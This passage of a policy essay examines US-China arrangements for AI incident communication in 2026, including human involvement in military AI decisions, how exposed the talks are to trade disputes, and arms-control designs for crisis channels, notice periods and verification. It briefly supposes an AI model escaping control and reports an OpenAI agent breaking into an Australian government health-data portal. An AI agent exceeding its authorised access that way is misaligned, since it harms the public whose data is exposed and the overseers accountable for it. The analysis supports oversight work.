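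Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China accepts that description, the agreement extends the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But Xi's words in the Chinese account are much more general, and a promise that only one side describes in detail will be hard to rely on in a crisis.

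There is even less evidence about the channel. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, an American think tank, told CCTV around the start of October that he understood it was already running. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says that in November Bessent was still describing it as something for the dialogue to create. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel may exist in some form, but there is no public evidence that anybody has used it.

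The governments also have not published which incidents would justify a call. Berkowitz (2026) noted this gap in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* as soon as they announced the channel. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said negotiators had run short of time in September and left specific issues for November. It suggested that they define a serious risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side stayed silent. Until they agree on these points, an official who learns that a model has escaped has to decide alone whether to tell a rival.

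The older military channels are a useful comparison because their meetings continued. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026), and officers held their annual talks on safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). China had cancelled the maritime talks in 2022, so a channel can come back after a crisis, although this one was missing for more than a year.

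### How exposed the AI talks are to linkage

The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent, who deals with trade, led the push for the channel. This probably helped the two sides reach an agreement, because both already had senior people in the room who wanted a deal. But it also means a trade dispute could stop the AI talks. The future of the tariff truce may depend on Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

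So far the two subjects have stayed fairly separate. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents met anyway. Bessent said afterwards that competition over AI would not affect their understanding on military decisions. Taiwan is the harder test, and in Shenzhen Xi warned Trump to do the right thing there if the United States wanted to avoid serious swings in the relationship. If China cuts ties again over Taiwan, an AI dialogue with no established routine would be one of the easiest things to drop.

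### Designs meant to last through a crisis

*Technical channels below the political level* work best when the people who run them don't need permission to talk. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review collisions and dangerous manoeuvres. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though the killing of an American officer in East Germany disrupted the 1985 session. Talks between officers can still be cancelled, as Beijing did with its maritime talks with the United States.

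Regular use should help keep a crisis channel working. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. The two governments could exchange a test message every day, so that they would discover a failure within a day. Cold War hotline operators tested their line even more often. If the governments used the channel only for real accidents, it could fail in January and nobody would know until an accident in June.

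With *automatic data exchange*, governments don't have to decide each time whether to share. Monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty continuously send seismic and radiation readings to Vienna, although the treaty has never come into force. Several Russian stations in the network stopped transmitting for days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in 2019, so a government can still interrupt an automatic system when the data become embarrassing, although in this case everyone could see that the readings had stopped.

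Regular reports could also make it less awkward to admit an AI accident. If a government sends an alert only after something goes wrong, the alert reveals a weakness, and perhaps a capability its rival didn't know about. If both sides report on the first of every month, even when there is nothing to report, a message attracts less attention, and the other side is more likely to notice if one is missing.

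*Exit notice periods* give the other side time to respond. Suppose two countries have paused a dangerous kind of training and each would need four months to restart it. If one leaves without warning, it gets a four-month head start. If it has to give three months' notice and keeps complying until the notice runs out, the head start falls to one month. INF and Open Skies required six months' notice, and New START required three. Putin avoided the notice period in 2023 by suspending New START instead of leaving it. An AI agreement should therefore specify whether suspension is allowed and what the other side may then stop doing.

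An agreement with an expiry date can also come up for renewal during a crisis. If two countries are in a serious crisis a third of the time, and an agreement needs renewing after 5, 10 and 15 years, there is about a 70% chance that at least one renewal will fall in a crisis. An agreement that continues until a party gives notice avoids this problem, but it can go out of date, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes as fast as AI does.

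The 1963 test ban and the SALT limits lasted partly because countries could verify compliance without relying on each other's goodwill. The SALT agreements also forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. Satellites can find large AI data centres and help analysts estimate how much power they use, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. An agreement that treats those two uses differently would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside the building.

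Such access is hard to get because it reveals more than whether a party is complying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where to attack. Similarly, an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is training might also learn how to copy the model. The safest starting point may be a limit that outsiders can check reasonably well, such as a cap on the size of data centres, even if it leaves out some dangerous work, as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

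None of these designs helps if a government doesn't know that an incident has happened. CCTV News reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026 and that the company publicly apologised on 28 September. No American federal law requires developers to report such a break-in to Washington. If the portal had been Chinese, the American officials on the incident channel might have first heard about the break-in from Beijing.
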